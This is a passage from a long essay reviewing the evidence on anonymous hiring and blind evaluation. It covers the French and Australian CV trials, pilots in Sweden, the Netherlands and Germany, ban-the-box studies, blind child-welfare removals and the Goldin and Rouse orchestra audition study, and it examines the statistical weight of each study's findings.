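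They also suggest that anonymity may have had no average effect on women because the body of the CV still revealed their sex. But if recruiters had generally worked this out, removing the header should also have made little difference to male recruiters. Perhaps most recruiters didn't look for clues to applicants' sex in the rest of the CV.

Anonymity may not simply have moved discrimination to the interview. With male recruiters, it raised women's chances of being hired, relative to men's, by 6.3 percentage points, though this estimate is significant only at the 10% level. A man who dislikes working with women can reject them as easily at the interview as on paper. If the estimate is right, these recruiters were instead overlooking women's CVs through habit or mistaken assumptions, and changed their minds once they had met the candidates.

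### Were the recruiters on their best behaviour?

The result for minority candidates needs more explanation, because many other experiments have found that employers discriminate against applicants with foreign-sounding names.

Firms in the trial knew researchers were watching them, so recruiters who received named CVs might have tried to look good by inviting more minority candidates than usual. Anonymity would then seem harmful only by comparison with that behaviour.

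To check whether firms had treated minority candidates better because they were being observed, the researchers followed up later vacancies at 146 of the firms that had received named CVs. Minority candidates at these firms were 1.4 percentage points less likely than others to get an interview during the trial, and 2.1 points more likely afterwards, when the firms had less reason to try to make a good impression. Both gaps are small, and if anything the firms became slightly more favourable to minority candidates. The researchers also checked for changes in the job market by looking at firms that had never taken part, and found no marked shift in the two groups' relative chances. Being observed therefore can't explain much of the result.

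### Which firms took part

Another possibility is that the trial attracted firms that were already helping minority candidates. Of the firms that received an offer, 62% accepted. But advisers made the offer for only about a quarter of the eligible vacancies, so the trial covered about one eligible vacancy in six. The sample therefore depended on which firms the advisers asked and which of those agreed. Later in the trial, advisers stopped presenting participation as a choice, and more firms accepted.

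The participating firms didn't look very different from those that refused. Their recruiters were similar in age, sex, education and family origin, and none of the participating firms held the official French diversity label. But they reported more staff training or other awareness work on discrimination, and they offered more skilled jobs.

At participating firms, minority candidates with named CVs had almost the same chance of an interview as other candidates, whereas at firms outside the trial they had a lower chance. According to J-PAL, the participating firms that received named CVs were twice as likely to interview minority candidates.

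In the anonymous arm, where recruiters judged the CVs without names, they chose 4.6% of the minority candidates and 17.8% of the other candidates, so they considered the minority candidates' CVs much weaker. Recruiters who could see the names invited the two groups at nearly equal rates. This suggests that these firms were not neutral, since their recruiters must have been giving minority candidates credit for something that the rest of the CV didn't show.

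Behaghel and colleagues doubted in 2011 that selection fully explained the result. They reasoned that a firm that practised positive discrimination would report it in the survey. But anonymity lowered minority candidates' relative chances by 20.7 points among firms that reported no action against discrimination, and by 10.2 points among firms that reported some. The difference is not statistically significant, though it is the opposite of what one would expect if committed firms drove the result.

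Favourable treatment may come from the individual recruiter, not from company policy as this argument assumes. The survey asked recruiters for the first names of friends, and the harm from anonymity was greatest, at 32.2 points, among the 65 who gave at least one Muslim or African name. With so few recruiters, the difference from the other 206 is again not significant, but it fits the idea that some recruiters were personally inclined to give these candidates a chance, whatever their employer's policy.

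### Gaps that recruiters could no longer explain

The researchers' other explanation is that removing names and addresses keeps recruiters from making allowances for weaknesses in an application. A recruiter who sees that a candidate lives in a poor suburb might put a thin work history down to the difficulty of finding work there. A recruiter might also forgive clumsy French if the candidate's name suggests that French is not their first language.

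In 2011 this was only a hypothesis, and the researchers were still coding the contents of the CVs. Their later analysis supports it. J-PAL reports that interrupted work histories were more common among minority candidates, and that participating firms gave less weight to interruptions and other negative signals when the candidate belonged to a minority. In their 2015 article, Behaghel and colleagues attribute their results to both the self-selection of firms and the loss of this leniency.

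The two explanations are compatible, since selection explains why so many recruiters in the trial were willing to make allowances, and contextual adjustment describes how they used the names. The finding about interruptions suggests that at least part of the help was an allowance for career gaps rather than a flat preference for minority candidates. It remains unclear whether the allowances were correct, that is, whether a minority candidate with a two-year gap was as good a worker as another candidate without one.

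The hypothesis also helps reconcile the trial with correspondence experiments, which use the same CVs for both groups and so remove differences between the groups' real CVs, such as any excess of career gaps. Behaghel and colleagues argue that a strong CV has few weaknesses for recruiters to excuse because of the name, so experiments with fictitious applicants mainly measure the penalty attached to the name. In a real pool of applicants, the same name can both count against a candidate and lead recruiters to excuse weaknesses in the CV, and anonymity removes both effects.

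The French government abandoned the policy in 2015, citing the trial as well as the cost and difficulty of anonymising CVs. J-PAL warns that a compulsory scheme might have had quite a different effect, because the firms that volunteered were not typical.

### Sixteen invented candidates in Australia

In 2016, the Australian government's behavioural economics team ran a trial to find out why women made up 59% of the Australian Public Service but only about 43% of its senior executives. *Going blind to see more clearly* (Hiscox, Oliver and colleagues, 2017) reports the results.

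More than 2,100 managers and executives in 14 agencies read CVs for sixteen invented candidates, and each shortlisted five for a senior post on an invented taskforce. The participants would normally help to fill such posts. A computer randomly assigned each participant to one of three versions of the CVs. The first gave eight candidates women's names and eight men's names. The second swapped the sexes, so that Gary Richards became Wendy Richards. The third identified candidates only by number. Three of the sixteen had names that suggested an Indian, Chinese or Middle Eastern background, and a ticked box identified one as Indigenous.

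The design made the mask on gender perfect. Nothing in the text could distinguish Gary from Wendy, as the text was identical.

The trial found a slight preference for women. Reviewers were 2.9% more likely to shortlist a CV with a woman's name than the same CV without a name, and 3.2% less likely to shortlist one with a man's name. Both differences are significant at the 99% level but small. A reviewer who picks five from sixteen gives the average candidate a 31% chance of being shortlisted. If 2.9% is a proportional change, as the wording implies, a woman's name raises that to about 32%. Women would then lose one place in roughly every fourteen shortlists if names were hidden.

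The estimates for minority candidates are larger and less certain. Reviewers were 8.6% more likely to shortlist minority women, and 5.8% more likely to shortlist minority men, when they could see the candidates' identities. For the Indigenous candidate, the increase was 22.2% when presented as a woman and 9.4% when presented as a man. Among individual minority candidates, only the difference for the Indigenous woman is significant at the 95% level, and that estimate comes from a single CV.

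The direction and strength of the bias also depended on who was reading:

| Reviewers | Extra chance for named minority women |
|---|---|
| Men | 13.6% |
| Women | 5.5% |
| Aged 40 and over | 10.0% |
| Under 40 | 5.8% |
| Human resources staff | 41.4% |

The figure for human resources staff is notable because they are the most likely to run a real recruitment. It may reflect their knowledge of the official diversity policy as much as what they do in practice. Reviewers at some agencies showed no significant favouritism, while those at one were 55.4% more likely to shortlist minority men when they could identify them. Hiscox warned in the trial plan that the trial might have too few participants to compare subgroups reliably, so the extreme figures probably overstate the differences.

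### What an invented vacancy can show

An experiment with an invented vacancy can isolate the effect of a name, because researchers can change the sex shown on half the applications and compare the shortlists. An employer filling a real post would not allow this. The Australian trial could also ask hundreds of people to judge the same sixteen candidates, which does not happen in ordinary recruitment.

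An exercise with invented candidates is less useful for predicting what reviewers do when the choice has consequences. Reviewers did not have to work with the people they shortlisted, defend the choice to a panel or disappoint a colleague who had applied for the same post. Someone who believes in promoting diversity, or wants to appear to, can act on that without facing any of this.

As a precaution, the researchers described the exercise in the invitation as a test of a new way to collect and review applications, and didn't mention gender or anonymity. At the end, they asked questions to identify participants who had guessed the purpose, and excluding those people did not change the results. These checks make it less likely that participants were deliberately performing for the researchers, but can't rule out that people act more generously whenever they know somebody will analyse what they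 do.

Participation was voluntary here too. According to the plan, about 22,000 officers were eligible, so roughly one in ten took part. A separate survey found that participants held much the same views on diversity and gender equality as other officers at their level, but this doesn't establish that the two groups would choose the same shortlist.

In the Australian trial, the researchers designed the sixteen invented candidates to be of similar overall quality and spread the strengths evenly among them. Unlike in the French trial, the minority candidates did not, as a group, have more career gaps or weaker French or English that a sympathetic reader might excuse. So the Australian result mostly reflects a simple preference, while the French result mixes preference with allowances for candidates' circumstances. This difference in design may be one reason the French effect was so much bigger.

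The reviewers in the trial by Hiscox and colleagues were senior public servants whose employer had announced a gender equality strategy in the year of the trial, so the result does not describe Australian employers in general. Hiscox and colleagues cite an earlier Australian experiment that sent fictitious CVs to real entry-level vacancies and found discrimination against ethnic minorities.

Canada's Public Service Commission tried name-blind screening in real recruitment. It reported in 2018 that hiding names neither helped nor hurt, on net, applicants from visible minorities, the official Canadian term for people who are neither white nor Indigenous. By itself, this result could mean that reviewers were unbiased or that applications still revealed minority status without names.

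### Comparing the trials

| | France | Australia |
|---|---|---|
| Who judged | Recruiters at firms that had agreed to take part | Public servants who had accepted an invitation |
| Treatment when names were visible | Allowances for minority candidates; men and women each favoured their own sex | Slight preference for women and minority candidates |
| Clues left after masking | Some, in the body of the CV | None to gender |
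| Stages measured | Interview, hiring and end of the trial period | Shortlist only |

In both trials, the recruiters or officers were on balance already helping minority candidates, and masking removed that help. The clearest bias against a disadvantaged group was among French men recruiting women, and masking reduced it, as its supporters had hoped. Both results fit a simple model in which masking removes any advantage or penalty the judge gives for identity. The trials are poor evidence for the broader claim that anonymity harms minorities, because neither tested masking mainly on judges who discriminate against them.

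The results also give little idea of what compulsory anonymity would do at the firms that stayed out of the French trial. Minority candidates were less likely than others to get interviews at those firms when names were visible, but that doesn't prove the firms were penalising them. The effect of anonymity depends on how the gap in interview rates with names compares with the gap without them. At the volunteer firms, the gap without names was 13 points. If the other firms received similar CVs and judged them in the same way, anonymity would bring their gaps to about 13 points too. That would help minority candidates only at firms where the gap had been larger. A firm with a gap of 8 points when names were visible would have been making allowances for minority candidates, and anonymity would widen its gap.

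An employer therefore can't tell from its existing interview rates whether hiding names would help. To find out, it has to get some of its recruiters to judge real applications without names and compare their choices with those of recruiters who see the names. This comparison covers only the first stage of hiring. The Australian trial stopped at the shortlist, and the French trial, which followed candidates through to hiring, had too few hires to establish with confidence whether the lost interviews led to lost jobs.

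## Anonymous hiring pilots and bans on asking about criminal records

Most employers that have tried anonymous applications did so without randomisation. A city hid names in some departments, or a company hid them from a certain date, and researchers later compared the results with jobs where names stayed visible. These pilots are weaker experiments than the French and Australian trials, but several took place at employers that had been interviewing minority applicants less often than other applicants, where hiding names is most likely to help.

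The simplest way to test anonymous hiring is to compare who was hired before and after it began. The Australian state of Victoria ran a programme called Recruit Smarter with 46 organisations, some of which removed name, age, gender and location from CVs. According to Apolitical, a news site for public servants, the state's Department of Treasury and Finance was 33% more likely to hire men than women before the change, and 8% more likely to hire women afterwards. A law firm that tried the same thing saw no significant change. Apolitical gives no sample sizes, and if the department hired few people, a swing this large could be due to chance. Some participants also reworded their job advertisements and trained staff about unconscious bias, so even a real change might not have come from anonymising CVs.

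### Comparing gaps in Gothenburg

A difference-in-differences comparison avoids some of these problems. It takes the gap between two groups where a policy applies and subtracts the gap between the same groups where it doesn't:

effect = (minority rate − majority rate, names hidden) − (minority rate − majority rate, names visible)

If jobs in one district attract fewer applicants, both groups' rates rise there, and looking at the gap between the groups removes most of that difference between districts. If minority applicants have less experience than others in both districts, subtracting one district's gap from the other's removes that effect too. But the method assumes that the two gaps would have been the same if neither district had hidden names, so it can't correct for something that affects one group in only one district, such as managers there who are friendlier to immigrants.

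Åslund and Nordström Skans (2007), in *Do anonymous job application procedures level the playing field?*, used this method in Gothenburg, Sweden. Two districts, Centrum and Kortedala, hid applicants' identities between October 2004 and June 2006, while a third, Gunnared, recruited as usual. The data cover 3,529 applicants for 109 openings, mostly in pre-schools, schools, health care and social services.

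Applicants for the anonymous jobs filled in a form about their education and experience. The instructions told them not to reveal their gender or ethnicity, or to name their university, since a foreign one would identify many immigrants. Managers chose whom to interview from the forms alone and then received the full applications, so they learned applicants' identities before meeting them.

The researchers recorded how well each applicant met the advertised requirements and compared applicants only with others who applied for the same job. The table shows the remaining gaps in percentage points for women compared to men and for applicants of non-Western origin compared to those of Swedish origin. The 95% intervals are calculated from the standard errors in the paper.

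| | Gap, names visible | Gap, names hidden | Effect of anonymity | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interview, women | −6.0 | +2.8 | +8.8 | +2.1 to +15.5 |
| Interview, non-Western origin | −8.9 | −0.4 | +8.4 | +0.4 to +16.4 |
| Job offer, women | −3.8 | +2.9 | +6.7 | +2.6 to +10.8 |
| Job offer, non-Western origin | −2.1 | −2.4 | −0.3 | −4.2 to +3.6 |

In the district that showed names, non-Western applicants were about half as likely to get an interview as similar Swedish applicants. With anonymous forms, the gap almost disappeared. Women got more interviews and job offers, but the researchers found no increase in offers to non-Western applicants.

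The city chose the pilot districts from volunteers rather than at random. It asked every part of its administration whether it wanted to take part, and seven were interested. Gunnared became the comparison because its personnel office was willing to help, even though the office thought anonymity would hinder its efforts to recruit a more diverse staff. Almost half of Gunnared's residents were born abroad, compared with 28% in Kortedala and about 15% in Centrum. Åslund and Nordström Skans compare the districts only during the pilot, so they can't show that the gaps were similar beforehand.

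Some of the background makes the interview result easier to believe. The penalty for immigrants in Gunnared was about as large as the one researchers had found by sending fictitious applications to Swedish employers, even though the district worked actively for diversity and might have been expected to penalise immigrants less than most employers do. The managers who chose the interviewees had no direct say in whether their district joined, and 60% of managers in the anonymous districts had a negative view of the method, compared with 20% in Gunnared.

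Anonymous jobs also attracted fewer applicants, about 23 each compared with about 45 for the others, perhaps because the extra form put people off. If it had put off weak minority applicants in particular, those who remained would have looked unusually good. The researchers checked the recorded qualifications and found, if anything, the opposite. The mix of jobs also differed, so the researchers gave more weight to the kinds of job that were common in the anonymous districts. Without that adjustment, the penalty for non-Western applicants in Gunnared was smaller.

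The process also didn't fully hide applicants' identities. About 11% of the anonymous forms named a place of education, some applicants phoned the manager, and managers could still identify some people. Excluding applications with signs of such leaks gave similar results.

### Did the discrimination move to the interview?

Taken literally, the last row of the table shows relocation, in that immigrants reached the interview and managers then turned them down. The published version of the study, Åslund and Skans (2012), comes close to this reading. Its abstract states that ethnic minorities were equally disadvantaged in job offers under both procedures, and suggests that ethnic discrimination may be harder to get around than gender discrimination.

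I would be wrong to read that much into 167 job offers, which is all that the dataset contains.

The penalty for non-Western applicants in Gunnared was 2.1 points, and the interval for the effect of anonymity runs from −4.2 to +3.6. Anonymity may therefore have removed the penalty or tripled it. According to the 2007 paper, statistical uncertainty rules out firm conclusions about a backlash.

A more direct test looks only at the people who reached an interview. If managers were using the interview to reject minority candidates they would otherwise have screened out on paper, non-Western interviewees should have done worse in the anonymous districts. They did an estimated 2 points worse, but the interval runs from 23 points worse to 19 points better. Even a clear drop would not necessarily show discrimination at the interview, because anonymity also changes who gets interviewed. A manager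 who discriminates on paper interviews only the strongest minority applicants, whereas anonymous applications let in more average ones, who would get fewer offers even from a fair panel.

The results for women are statistically stronger but odd. Among people who were interviewed, women's chance of an offer relative to men's was 24 percentage points higher in the anonymous districts, even though managers there had everyone's full application by then. Anonymity should, if anything, have lowered women's success rate at interview, because it let in women who would previously have missed the cut. Part of the difference may therefore be that managers in Gunnared were keener on hiring men. About 85% of the staff in these districts were women, and Swedish law lets employers prefer the under-represented sex when qualifications are equal, so some of the apparent discrimination against women may have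 been a lawful preference for men.

### Two rounds in Nijmegen

The Dutch city of Nijmegen ran a pilot from August 2006 to February 2007 that left less room for self-selection. The organisers, rather than the departments, chose which of the city's seven departments would hide applicants' identities. The choice wasn't random, but they tried to make the masking and non-masking groups similar in size and share of immigrant staff. The city never announced which departments were masking, so applicants couldn't seek out anonymous jobs or avoid them. Staff whited out names, email addresses, birthplaces and nationalities and left the rest of the CV and letter unchanged.

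Bøg and Kranendonk (2011), in *Labor Market Discrimination of Minorities?*, analysed 1,200 applications for 37 vacancies. They counted applicants as minority members if their surnames sounded non-Western.

| | Names visible | Names hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Minority applicants invited | 8.7% | 8.8% |
| Other applicants invited | 15.7% | 9.6% |
| Minority applicants offered a job | 3.8% | 2.9% |
| Other applicants offered a job | 7.4% | 3.0% |

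Masking closed the gap in invitations because the majority's invitation rate fell, while the minority's did not rise. But the masked departments also had more applicants per vacancy, and their overall invitation rate was about a third lower. If the minority's rate had fallen by the same proportion, only about 5.7% of minority applicants would have been invited, so they probably gained relative to everyone else.

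After adjusting for applicants' characteristics and the vacancy, Bøg and Kranendonk found a gap of 8.7 points when names were visible and estimated that masking cut it by 5.6 points. The 95% interval runs from a cut of 13.4 points to an increase of 2.2, so the study can't rule out that masking had no effect. They call the policy successful because they detected no gap once names were hidden, but a gap can be too small to detect in one group of departments without being reliably smaller than the gap in the other.

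The paper's subtitle is "Yes, but not in Job Offers", but its evidence on job offers is very thin. With names visible, other applicants were nearly twice as likely as minority applicants to get an offer. Bøg and Kranendonk couldn't establish that this gap was more than chance, but only seven minority applicants received an offer in the whole pilot, four with names visible and three with names hidden. Those numbers are too small to show that there was no discrimination in job offers.

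The council had doubts about the first round and ran another from May 2007 to January 2008, with 48 openings and 1,393 applicants. The departments swapped roles, so those that had hidden names now showed them. This time there was no overall gap in invitations, even in the departments that showed names.

One possible reason is that recruiters had learned how the council was judging them, because its published evaluation of the first round compared the overall percentages of minority and other applicants invited. Many recruiters were sceptical about anonymity, and a renewed gap might have made anonymous hiring permanent. Bøg and Kranendonk suspected that recruiters had balanced the totals without treating people equally at each level. With names visible, majority applicants were 24 percentage points more likely to be invited for the jobs that required the most education, 14 points more likely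 for those in the middle, and 4 points less likely for those that required the least. Only the 24-point gap is significant at the 5% level, so this explanation is unproven. Still, recruiters can easily pass a fairness test if they know it depends on one overall number.

### A larger Dutch study and a staffing agency's test

The municipality of The Hague began hiding applicants' identities in 2016. *The effects of and support for anonymous job application procedures*, by Blommaert and Coenders, compares the municipality's recruitment in 2016 and 2017 with that in 2015. Radboud University's *More objective application procedures ensure greater equality in selection* reports over 7,000 applications, about twice as many as in Gothenburg.

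In 2015, applicants without a migration background were twice as likely to get an interview as those with one, and three times as likely as applicants with a Turkish, Moroccan, Surinamese or Antillean background. After the change, the ratio fell to between 1 and 1.5. The improvement in interviews was statistically significant for the largest non-Western groups. Minority applicants' hiring rates also rose, but the rise was significant in 2016 and not in 2017.

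This is the best evidence from the pilots that extra interviews can turn into jobs for ethnic minorities. The comparison is with an earlier year at the same employer, so other changes in The Hague's recruitment after 2015 could have contributed to the result.

Minority applicants did better with standard forms than when staff removed details by hand. The fields on a standard form limit what the recruiter will see, while staff using correction fluid have to find every clue to an applicant's identity. In Gothenburg, the districts gave up converting ordinary applications by hand because it took too long.

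In The Hague, only 7% of managers believed that a migration background strongly affects an applicant's chances, compared with 37% of applicants and 42% of the general public.

The staffing agency Manpower had earlier concluded that anonymous applications were pointless. According to DutchNews.nl's *‘Anonymous job applications don’t work’* (2008), Manpower had 761 applications examined twice, with and without name, age, sex and place of birth, and found no real difference in how they fared. Almost half of the 96 minority applicants were turned down for lack of experience, compared with 26% of native Dutch applicants. Judging the same application both ways is a good test of equal treatment, but 96 people are too few to reveal moderate bias, and Manpower was testing itself. If its finding is right, a difference in experience held these applicants back, and hiding their identities would not change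 that.

### Eight German employers with eight starting points

Germany's anti-discrimination agency launched an anonymous hiring pilot in November 2010, after a study with fictitious applications found that a Turkish-sounding name cut the chance of an interview invitation by 14 percentage points. Five companies and three public employers volunteered, including Deutsche Post and L'Oréal. The Local's *No-name job letters 'help women and migrants'* (2012) reported that there were 8,500 anonymous applications and that women and foreigners were more likely to get an interview when they applied anonymously.

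The detailed results don't support such a general claim. Krause, Rinne and Zimmermann (2012), in *Anonymous Job Applications in Europe*, had usable data on nine recruitment processes, each with between 27 and just over 800 applications. In two, anonymity appeared to end discrimination against women. Applicants in those two had six to eight years of experience on average, and the researchers suggest that recruiters had been worrying about women having children. In another process, anonymity seemed to end favourable treatment of migrants. In two more it changed nothing, apparently because there had been no discrimination to begin with.

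The comparison groups were poor, and in one hiring process the results changed with the group used. An employer reviewed 809 young applicants anonymously and invited about a third of them. Krause and colleagues first compared them with the 1,357 people who had applied with names the year before. On that comparison, anonymity raised migrants' chances by about 30 percentage points and made no clear difference to women's. They then compared the same 809 people with 129 who had applied earlier that year, before masking began. On this second comparison, anonymity lowered women's chances by about 14 points and had no detectable effect on migrants'. Only about 3% of the anonymous applicants, or roughly 25 people, were migrants, so a few decisions could have produced the 30-point gain.

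Krause and colleagues describe their results as indications of possible effects. They expect anonymity would do more good at a typical German employer, because most of the employers that volunteered for the pilot were already taking steps to promote minority groups. That is plausible and fits the French trial, but the pilot didn't test it.

Recruiters reported few practical problems. They especially liked not seeing a photograph, which they thought often gave a misleading first impression. Of the survey respondents who had used an anonymous form, 48% preferred it and 31% preferred an ordinary application. In Victoria, however, some applicants got tired of retyping their CVs into a form and wrote "See resume" in the boxes.

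The same three researchers also ran a small randomised trial, so they didn't have to look for a comparison group. In *Anonymous Job Applications of Fresh Ph.D. Economists*, Krause-Pilatus, Rinne and Zimmermann (2011) studied new PhDs who applied to a European research institution. Women were more likely than men to get an interview when names were visible, and anonymity removed this advantage. Recruiters also weighted some professional signals differently when applications were anonymous. An employer that wants more women economists would therefore have to keep names visible or find another way to attract women.

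### Hiding a criminal record but not race

Many American states and cities bar employers from asking about criminal records on application forms, though employers can usually still ask later. The policy is known as "ban the box", after the box that applicants with a record had to tick. Unlike mediators that mask which group a person belongs to, the bans hide a fact about the individual, but they still give good evidence of what employers do when they lose information they want. Black men are more likely than white men to have a record, so an employer who can't ask may use race, which a name often reveals, to guess who has one.

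For *Ban the Box, Criminal Records, and Racial Discrimination*, Agan and Starr (2018) sent about 15,000 fictitious online applications to employers in New Jersey and New York City before and after bans on asking about criminal records took effect there. The applicants were all young men. The researchers created them in pairs, one Black and one white, and sent both applications to the same store, according to J-PAL's *Examining Employer Race-based Discrimination Before and After Ban the Box*. They randomly varied whether an applicant had a felony conviction, a high-school diploma or a gap in employment.

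Employers that asked about criminal records were 63% more likely to call back an applicant without a record than one with a record. Before the bans, white applicants to these employers got 7% more callbacks than similar Black applicants. After the employers removed the question, white applicants got 43% more.

Agan and Starr think employers relied on an exaggerated idea of how many Black men have felony convictions. A rough calculation supports them. It assumes that an employer calls back 100 applicants with a known record for every 163 without one, and treats an applicant whose record is hidden according to the chance that he has one. It also assumes that the original 7% gap persists and that the employer believes no white applicant has a record. To produce a 43% gap, the employer would then have to believe that about 65% of Black applicants had a felony conviction. These applicants were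 about 21 or 22, and the true figure for that age is far lower.

Black men with no record lose the most from this kind of guessing, because a ban stops them from showing employers that the stereotype doesn't apply to them. White men with a record gain the most, because employers assume they have none.

It is less clear how much the bans affected employment. In *The unintended consequences of "ban the box"*, Doleac and Hansen (2018) studied how people's chances of having a job changed when bans took effect in different places. According to Econofact, employment fell by 5.1% among young Black men without a college degree, and the effect grew over time. Other groups gained, including highly educated Black women and older, low-skilled Black men, according to Deborah Kreuze's summary of the study for the National Bureau of Economic Research. Perhaps employers who wanted to avoid young men with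 recent convictions turned to people they thought less likely to have one.

*Revisiting the Unintended Consequences of Ban the Box* (Burton and Wasser, 2025) casts doubt on the fall in employment. Burton and Wasser found that Doleac and Hansen had miscoded some of the laws. After correcting the errors, they got similar estimates from the Current Population Survey, one of the two government surveys used in the original study. But with the other, the American Community Survey, they could no longer rule out that the bans had no effect. The results from the two surveys differed by more than chance would explain. Since both surveys cover the same country and the same laws, at least one of the estimates must be misleading.

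Some employers also responded to the bans by demanding more education and experience, which shifts the burden to applicants who lack those qualifications.

The callback experiment is therefore good evidence that hiding a record can make employers discriminate more by race, but whether the bans reduce overall employment remains unsettled. The callback and employment findings can both be right, because a callback is only an early step towards a job, and employment figures also include people with records, whom the bans may have helped.

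The danger with a masking mediator is that it may hide facts about an individual but leave their group visible. Suppose Elif Kaya's CV also included a certificate showing that she speaks excellent German. A mediator might delete the certificate, because native speakers rarely have one, but still show that she speaks Turkish. A recruiter who thinks that Turkish speakers write poor German would then not see the only evidence that Elif writes it well. She would be better protected if the mediator removed both details or kept both.

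### Removing children from their families without knowing their race

Some American child-welfare agencies have also masked race when deciding whether to take a child into foster care. In a "blind removal", staff delete race, and details that hint at it, from the case file before a committee makes the decision. Nassau County in New York reported that the share of Black children among removals fell sharply after it adopted the practice, and other places followed its example.

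The economists Baron and Goldstein and the social-work researcher Ryan re-examined these early claims, which relied on a simple before-and-after comparison. They also evaluated blind removals in Michigan and found little effect on the racial gap in removal decisions, which was already small among the families whose cases reached the committee. Decisions took longer, which matters when a child may be in danger. Black families are much more likely than white families to be investigated, and this disparity arises before a committee reads a masked file.

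## Blind auditions and blind review of scientific work

A CV describes a person, so masking one means deciding what to cut. In an audition or a research proposal, judges assess the work itself, which they can in principle do without knowing who produced it. The Boston Symphony Orchestra began auditioning players behind a screen in 1952, and supporters of anonymous hiring often cite orchestras as proof that masking works.

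Until the 1970s, music directors largely picked the players in the major American orchestras, mostly from the male students of a small group of teachers. Over the next two decades, most orchestras began to advertise their vacancies widely, put players on the audition committee and hide candidates behind a screen. Women made up about 10% of new hires before 1970 and about 35% by the 1990s. In *Orchestrating Impartiality*, Goldin and Rouse (2000) tried to estimate how much of that rise came from the screen.

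### The same musicians with and without a screen

Eight major orchestras gave Goldin and Rouse their confidential audition records, which run from the late 1950s to 1995 and cover 7,065 musicians in 588 rounds. An audition begins with a preliminary round, sometimes continues with a semifinal and ends with a final, which the music director attends. The committee can advance any number of players from the earlier rounds, but the final usually has one winner. The orchestras used a screen in most preliminary rounds and semifinals in the sample, but in only 17% of finals.

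In a simple comparison of all the men and women, men did better than women behind the screen. In preliminary rounds that led straight to a final, women were 1.2 percentage points more likely than men to advance when the committee could see them, and 4.8 points less likely when it couldn't. Goldin and Rouse suspected that screens had attracted weaker female candidates, so they looked at musicians who had played the same kind of round with and without a screen. The figures in the table are for appearances rather than individual musicians.

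| Success rate | Women, screen | Women, no screen | Men, screen | Men, no screen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preliminary, straight to final | 28.6% of 112 | 19.3% of 93 | 20.2% of 247 | 22.5% of 187 |
| Preliminary, then semifinal | 20.0% of 20 | 13.3% of 15 | 8.3% of 12 | 0% of 8 |
| Semifinal | 38.5% of 65 | 56.8% of 44 | 36.8% of 68 | 29.5% of 44 |
| Final | 23.5% of 17 | 8.7% of 23 | 0% of 12 | 13.3% of 15 |
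| Hired, whole audition | 2.7% of 445 | 1.7% of 599 | 2.6% of 816 | 2.7% of 1,102 |

Women did better behind the screen at every stage except the semifinal, but some of these groups are very small. The row for finals contains only eight wins, four of them by women behind a screen.

Goldin and Rouse then estimated the effect with a regression, which in simplified form is

chance of success = musician's own baseline + γ × screen + δ × (woman and screen) + other factors

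The baseline accounts for each musician's ability, as long as that doesn't change over time, so the estimate comes from musicians who auditioned both with and without a screen. γ is the effect of the screen on men, and δ is the additional effect on women. The other factors include the year and the number of competitors. The table gives δ in percentage points, with 95% confidence intervals calculated from the paper's standard errors.

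| Stage | Extra effect on women | Standard error | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preliminary, straight to final | +11.1 | 6.7 | −2.0 to +24.2 |
| Preliminary, then semifinal | −2.5 | 25.1 | −51.7 to +46.7 |
| Semifinal | −23.5 | 13.3 | −49.6 to +2.6 |
| Final | +33.1 | 18.1 | −2.4 to +68.6 |
| Hired, whole audition | +0.6 | 1.3 | −1.9 to +3.1 |

All five intervals include zero. Goldin and Rouse then used census data on first names to handle musicians whose sex was uncertain. This raised the estimate for preliminary rounds that led straight to a final to 13.9 points (standard error 6.6), which is just significant at the 5% level.

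In the semifinals, women did worse with a screen, and this result is nearly as strong statistically as the favourable ones. Goldin and Rouse suggest that committees may have been practising a form of affirmative action. A committee unsure about a woman after the preliminary round could hear her again in the semifinal, often on the same day, and make a point of sending her to the final if she was good enough. It could do this only if it could see her. This explanation fits the idea that hiding identity prevents favourable treatment as well as discrimination, but Goldin and Rouse offered it after seeing the result, and chance is a reasonable explanation too.

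For the whole audition, the data are consistent both with the screen having no effect and with it more than doubling a woman's chance of being hired. Because that chance was 1.7% without a screen, an increase of 3.1 percentage points, the top of the interval, would have made a large difference to women's careers despite being small in absolute terms.

Also, all the preliminary rounds without a screen in the same-musician table come from a single orchestra, whose habits could account for some of the difference. To check, Goldin and Rouse pooled the rounds from three orchestras that had changed their policy and compared each orchestra only with itself. The screen's extra effect on women was 4.1 points, with a standard error of 3.9.

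### Where the famous percentages come from

Goldin and Rouse write that the screen raises by 50% the probability that a woman advances from "certain preliminary rounds". The likely source is the first row of the same-musician table, where women's success rate rises from 19.3% to 28.6%, an increase of 48%. The 9.3-point difference has a standard error of about 6. People who repeat the 50% figure tend to leave out that it applies only to certain preliminary rounds. Reason's *A Famous Study Found That Blind Auditions Reduced Sexism in the Orchestra*, for example, describes it as an increase in the odds for female auditioners in general. The claim that the screen increased women's chances in the final "severalfold" appears to come from the row with eight wins.

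The published paper attributes to the screen 30% of the rise in women's share of new hires and possibly 25% of the rise in their share of orchestra seats. The earlier working paper, Goldin and Rouse (1997), also titled *Orchestrating Impartiality*, gave ranges of 30% to 55% and 25% to 46%. Some accounts instead attribute 25% to 40% of the rise in women's numbers to the screen. That range isn't in the published paper and may be a garbled version of the working paper's ranges.

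The published percentages come from the personnel lists of eleven orchestras, not from the audition records. Once an orchestra used screens, a vacancy was an estimated 7.5 percentage points more likely to go to a woman, which is 30% of the 25-point rise in women's share of new hires. For the other percentage, Goldin and Rouse imagined an orchestra of 100 players that hires two people a year for 25 years. An extra 7.5 points on 50 hires adds 3.75 women, which is 25% of the actual increase of 15. The 7.5-point estimate is not statistically significant, because the standard error of the underlying coefficient is about three quarters as large as the coefficient. The true value of both percentages could therefore be zero.

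The share of women grew greatly at all five top-ranked orchestras, including the Cleveland Orchestra, which had no blind round when Goldin and Rouse wrote. Something other than screens must have been changing too, and Goldin and Rouse attribute about a third of the rise in female hiring to the larger number of women who auditioned.

### The criticism of 2019 and the case for the study

For almost twenty years few people questioned the study in public. Then the data scientist Jonatan Pallesen published *Orchestrating false beliefs about gender discrimination*, which argued that the paper contains no statistically significant evidence that blind auditions help women. Pallesen points out that the simple comparison favours men and that the samples of repeat musicians are too small to support any conclusion. The main regression table does include one p-value below 0.05, for finals, but it is one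 of eight, and a standard correction for running eight tests raises it from 0.042 to 0.33. (That test also asks whether women did better behind a screen than in front of the committee, not whether they gained on men.)

The statistician Andrew Gelman called Goldin and Rouse's results "not very impressive at all", according to Reason, and objected to making so much of estimates with such large standard errors. He also couldn't work out how they had arrived at 50%. Christina Hoff Sommers of the American Enterprise Institute then brought the criticism to a wider audience in the Wall Street Journal, adding that the Australian trial with sixteen invented candidates had found the opposite.

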